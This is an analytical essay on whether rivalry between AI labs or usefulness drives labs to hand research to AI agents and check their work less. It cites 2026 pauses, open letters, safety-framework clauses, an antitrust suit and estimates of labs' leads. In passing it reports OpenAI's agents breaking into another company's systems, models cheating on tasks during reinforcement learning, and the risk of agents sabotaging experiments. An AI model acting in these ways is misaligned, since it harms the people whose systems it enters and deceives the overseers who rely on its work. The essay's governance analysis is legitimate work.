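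According to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, Anthropic told investors that its annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Suppose that a new model would raise this by 10%, and that careful checking delays the model by a month (both figures are invented). The delay would cost Anthropic about $540 million even if it had no rivals. If a rival releases a good model during that month and takes 5% of Anthropic's business for a year, Anthropic loses another $3.25 billion, and rivalry accounts for about six sevenths of the total loss. If the rival takes only 0.5% of the business, rivalry accounts for well under half.

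So the importance of rivalry depends a lot on how readily customers switch, and the labs haven't published figures on that.

### Motives that need no rival

Some heavy users of AI aren't in a race. The open-source programmers in METR's second trial weren't competing to build better models, yet many refused to work without AI. OpenAI's lawyers took up agents about four months after its engineers did, though drafting contracts faster wouldn't put a lab ahead in the race. So usefulness alone would probably have led people to delegate work quickly. Research use at OpenAI did grow about four times as much as legal use over the same seven months, and rivalry may explain some of the difference. But agents are also particularly good at code, so we can't tell how much rivalry contributed.

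Labs also have ambitions that don't depend on having competitors. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman give scientific discovery, new businesses and medical treatments as reasons to keep building smarter AI. Dario Amodei has a personal reason for urgency, recalling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later.

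Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers defense the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and that people have a narrow window to secure critical systems with the best models. He also expects to need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections. A lab without commercial rivals could find this argument convincing if it feared criminals or hostile states.

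The defense argument still depends on the threat from somebody else's AI. If every developer slowed down together, attackers would get dangerous models later, and defenders would need theirs less urgently. The argument also supports training strong models better than it supports letting them do AI research with little checking. A lab can build a model that finds security holes while people choose and check the experiments that go into it. Pachocki himself warns that defense mustn't become an excuse for recklessness, and he calls racing forward at all costs absurd.

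Safety research gives labs a more direct reason to delegate. Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics if it focused on that, but the company doesn't prioritize it, because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. He adds that progress on safety has usually been tied to progress on capabilities. For example, researchers could monitor models' written reasoning only once they had built models that reason in writing. If he is right, even a lab that cared only about safety would hand over a lot of research.

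But Pachocki also gives the most direct evidence that rivalry drives delegation. He writes that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He adds that he doesn't mean that greatly accelerating research is the right collective choice, especially in the short term. The labs in the two-lab model are in the same position, since each delegates more than it would if it could bind its rival to delegate less too.

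### "Intense competitive pressure"

In July 2026, AI lab employees sent the US government a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked it to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter said that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a situation in which everyone might be safer slowing down together, but anyone who slows alone risks defeat.

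These people know the pressure firsthand. But blaming rivals is also convenient for anyone who runs a lab, because it makes a choice look necessary. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Other critics suspected the large labs of using safety to keep smaller competitors out.

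Competitive pressure is a less useful excuse for ordinary employees, who don't set the pace. A copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories on the first day were anonymous. Someone who only wanted to make their employer look good would have had little reason to hide their name, so many of these people were probably sincere. Insiders' beliefs matter even if they are wrong, because a lab acts on its own estimate of what it would lose by falling behind. But we can't tell from a signature whether the pressure has led anyone to check an agent's work less carefully.

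Investors' complaints are harder to dismiss as excuses. 刘 reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had disclosed revenue of over $11.5 billion for the same quarter, and some OpenAI shareholders were disappointed that the company wasn't catching up. News of their disappointment came out within about a day of OpenAI announcing that it was slowing its training.

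### What the safety frameworks allow

The labs' written safety policies are better evidence than an open letter, because in them a lab says what it will do if a rival is less careful. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers AI self-improvement as well as biological, chemical and cyber risks. Under it, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

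Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause in 2025. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic promised that it would in that case acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

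This reasoning has some basis beyond competition. If criminals can already use a rival's model to design a weapon, a second lab's safeguards protect the public less. The reasoning is much weaker for research agents, because one lab's failure to control its agents doesn't make another lab's agents less likely to sabotage an experiment, so the two risks add up.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy's core pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, according to Frontier Voices' *Competition*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that month that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A lab without rivals might also have wanted to escape such a demanding promise, but it could not have given this reason, and Anthropic risked its reputation for safety by giving it. Of all the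 public evidence, this decision most clearly suggests that rivalry changed what a lab was willing to commit to.

### Slowing down anyway

OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026 even though it was well behind Anthropic in revenue and its investors were impatient, which shows that competition still leaves labs a choice. Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until there are shared safety standards.

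Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab has paused training for safety or for convenience. 刘 mentions commenters who suspected that labs might start citing safety to explain training runs that were going badly. OpenAI was also short of computing power. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of demand for Astra, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company short of computing power gives up less by training less. But convenience is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

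Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI says its second pause, in September, came "at a real competitive cost". If so, OpenAI was under competitive pressure and withstood it for a while. That is consistent with the racing argument if the argument is only that labs won't accept long delays.

Altman and Brockman made their November proposal partly so that cautious labs wouldn't be left behind. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that the two didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

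If usefulness alone set the pace, a lab worried about its agents could slow down without its rivals' agreement. The proposal is therefore some evidence that rivalry matters. It also suggests that the leaders of at least one lab think they can change the terms of the race.

OpenAI's preferred yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki published the company's figures on November 22. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. So at least one act of openness led a rival to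 reciprocate, although sharing a chart is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than slowing down.

Kaplan also said that perplexity would make a poor limit by itself because it misses much of what makes models capable, labs could easily game it, and it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which it doesn't measure. That would be unfortunate, because models have learned to cheat on their tasks during reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity wouldn't restrict delegation either, since a lab could stop just short of the limit and let its existing agents choose every experiment.

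*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which is closer to a limit on delegation. Amodei had already committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, whether or not other labs did the same, and the evaluators have since started work.

He also argues that competition can make labs more careful. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. That seems plausible for things recruits can see, such as whether a lab admits outside evaluators. Recruits can't see how carefully a lab's staff read agents' reports on their experiments, so competition for talent won't do much to improve that.

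### The antitrust dispute

At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui. Amodei's first essay on pacing came out soon afterward. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab xAI, responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported.

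The two-lab model helps explain why courts might be suspicious of an agreement between labs to delegate less. Both labs gain from the agreement even if they care nothing about safety, while their customers might wait longer for better models. A judge can't tell from the agreement alone whether the labs are preventing harm or protecting their profits.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that the risk of antitrust scrutiny could deter labs from testing models together and sharing information, even when this would clearly help. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, whereas Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. In November,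 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The lawsuit is an obstacle to any agreement about speed. But it doesn't excuse a lab for checking its agents too little, because the lab can review their work more carefully without anyone's permission.

So far the US government hasn't arranged an agreement on speed either. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

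Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. But until China agrees to limits, American labs can say at least one rival won't wait for them. The economist Christian Catalini had raised this objection to the July letter, asking, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?"

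### Employees' fears and unreleased models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

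The fear that companies will choose profits over safety doesn't show that rivalry is to blame, because a monopolist can make that choice too. OpenAI and Anthropic were also holding back models that they could presumably have sold, so they don't seem to have been pursuing customers regardless of the consequences. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

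Some employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would reduce the risk of customers misusing them, but the lab could still use the models for its own research. Two labs could race to improve their models this way without releasing anything. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

### How much slack a lead gives

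The labs' lead over models that anyone can download is fairly short. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American downloadable model was about six months behind. The gap varies with the skill. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated in October that downloadable models were six to seven months behind.

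If a leading lab pauses for two weeks and its followers don't, it loses about 15% of a three-month lead. If it instead slows its research by a fifth to allow more checking, the lead lasts 15 months. But Cotra expected the top labs to be within a month of each other. The pause would use up almost half of a one-month lead, and the slower pace would use up all of it in five months. The leading labs can therefore be somewhat cautious if they are worried about downloadable models, but much less so if they are worried about each other.

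These figures probably exaggerate how much a developer loses by slowing down, because followers learn from leaders. Some developers train their models on the output of a rival's model, a practice called distillation, and Anthropic has called for a crackdown on it, according to Willison. If the leader delays its next model, anyone who copies it has to wait too. Amodei similarly argues that the leader speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

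Public models also don't fully show who is ahead. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November, that appear in Kaplan's charts. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Unless Chinese developers have unreleased models that are just as far ahead of their public ones, Anthropic's lead over them is longer than Raschka's comparison suggests. But a lab that can't see its rivals' internal models has to guess how much it can slow down without falling behind, and it will probably underestimate this if it is afraid of losing.

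A lab with a wide lead gives up less by being cautious. Time reported that under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, the company would delay development if its leaders considered it the front-runner and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. On those terms, a lab in a close race commits to very little. But a lab could also use a wide lead to improve its models in secret, and outsiders would then be unlikely to notice if agents had started to set the research agenda.

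The leader also has a selfish reason to want everyone to slow down. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and writes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's sale of shares to the public. OpenAI can't have been protecting a lead in revenue when it proposed limits in November. But a company that is behind may like a limit that its rival would reach first, so OpenAI's proposal doesn't prove good faith either.

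### Telling the two explanations apart

Usefulness can account for most of the growth in what agents do, while rivalry better explains why labs are reluctant to slow down alone. We don't know which of them has more influence on how carefully labs check their agents. Several observations would help:

| What to watch | If rivalry sets the pace | If usefulness sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a stronger model | The lab shortens its reviews and safety tests in the following weeks | The lab spends as long on them as before |
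| A lab's lead grows | Its staff check agents more | Its staff check agents more only if the agents become less reliable |
| Legal and research work of similar risk | Staff check the research less carefully | Staff check both about equally |
| Regulators explain which safety agreements are legal | Labs sign one fairly soon | Labs find other reasons to wait |

The first of these is the most direct, but a lab's own agents may improve in the same weeks that a rival releases a model. The lab should therefore compare reviews of the same kind of code change by the same agent. If its engineers spend a median of 20 minutes on each review before the release and 12 minutes a month later, and more defects get through, that would point to rivalry. If review time instead fell gradually all year as the agents improved, with no rise in defects, usefulness would be the better explanation. Labs would have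 to publish their review times for anyone else to make this comparison.

Regulators could run the last test without data from the labs. If they issued clear guidance on antitrust law and the American labs still hadn't agreed on anything a few months later, fear of that law would no longer be a good explanation for their failure to agree. The labs could still cite competition from China, but they would find it much harder to answer Sinofsky's remark that they could just stop.
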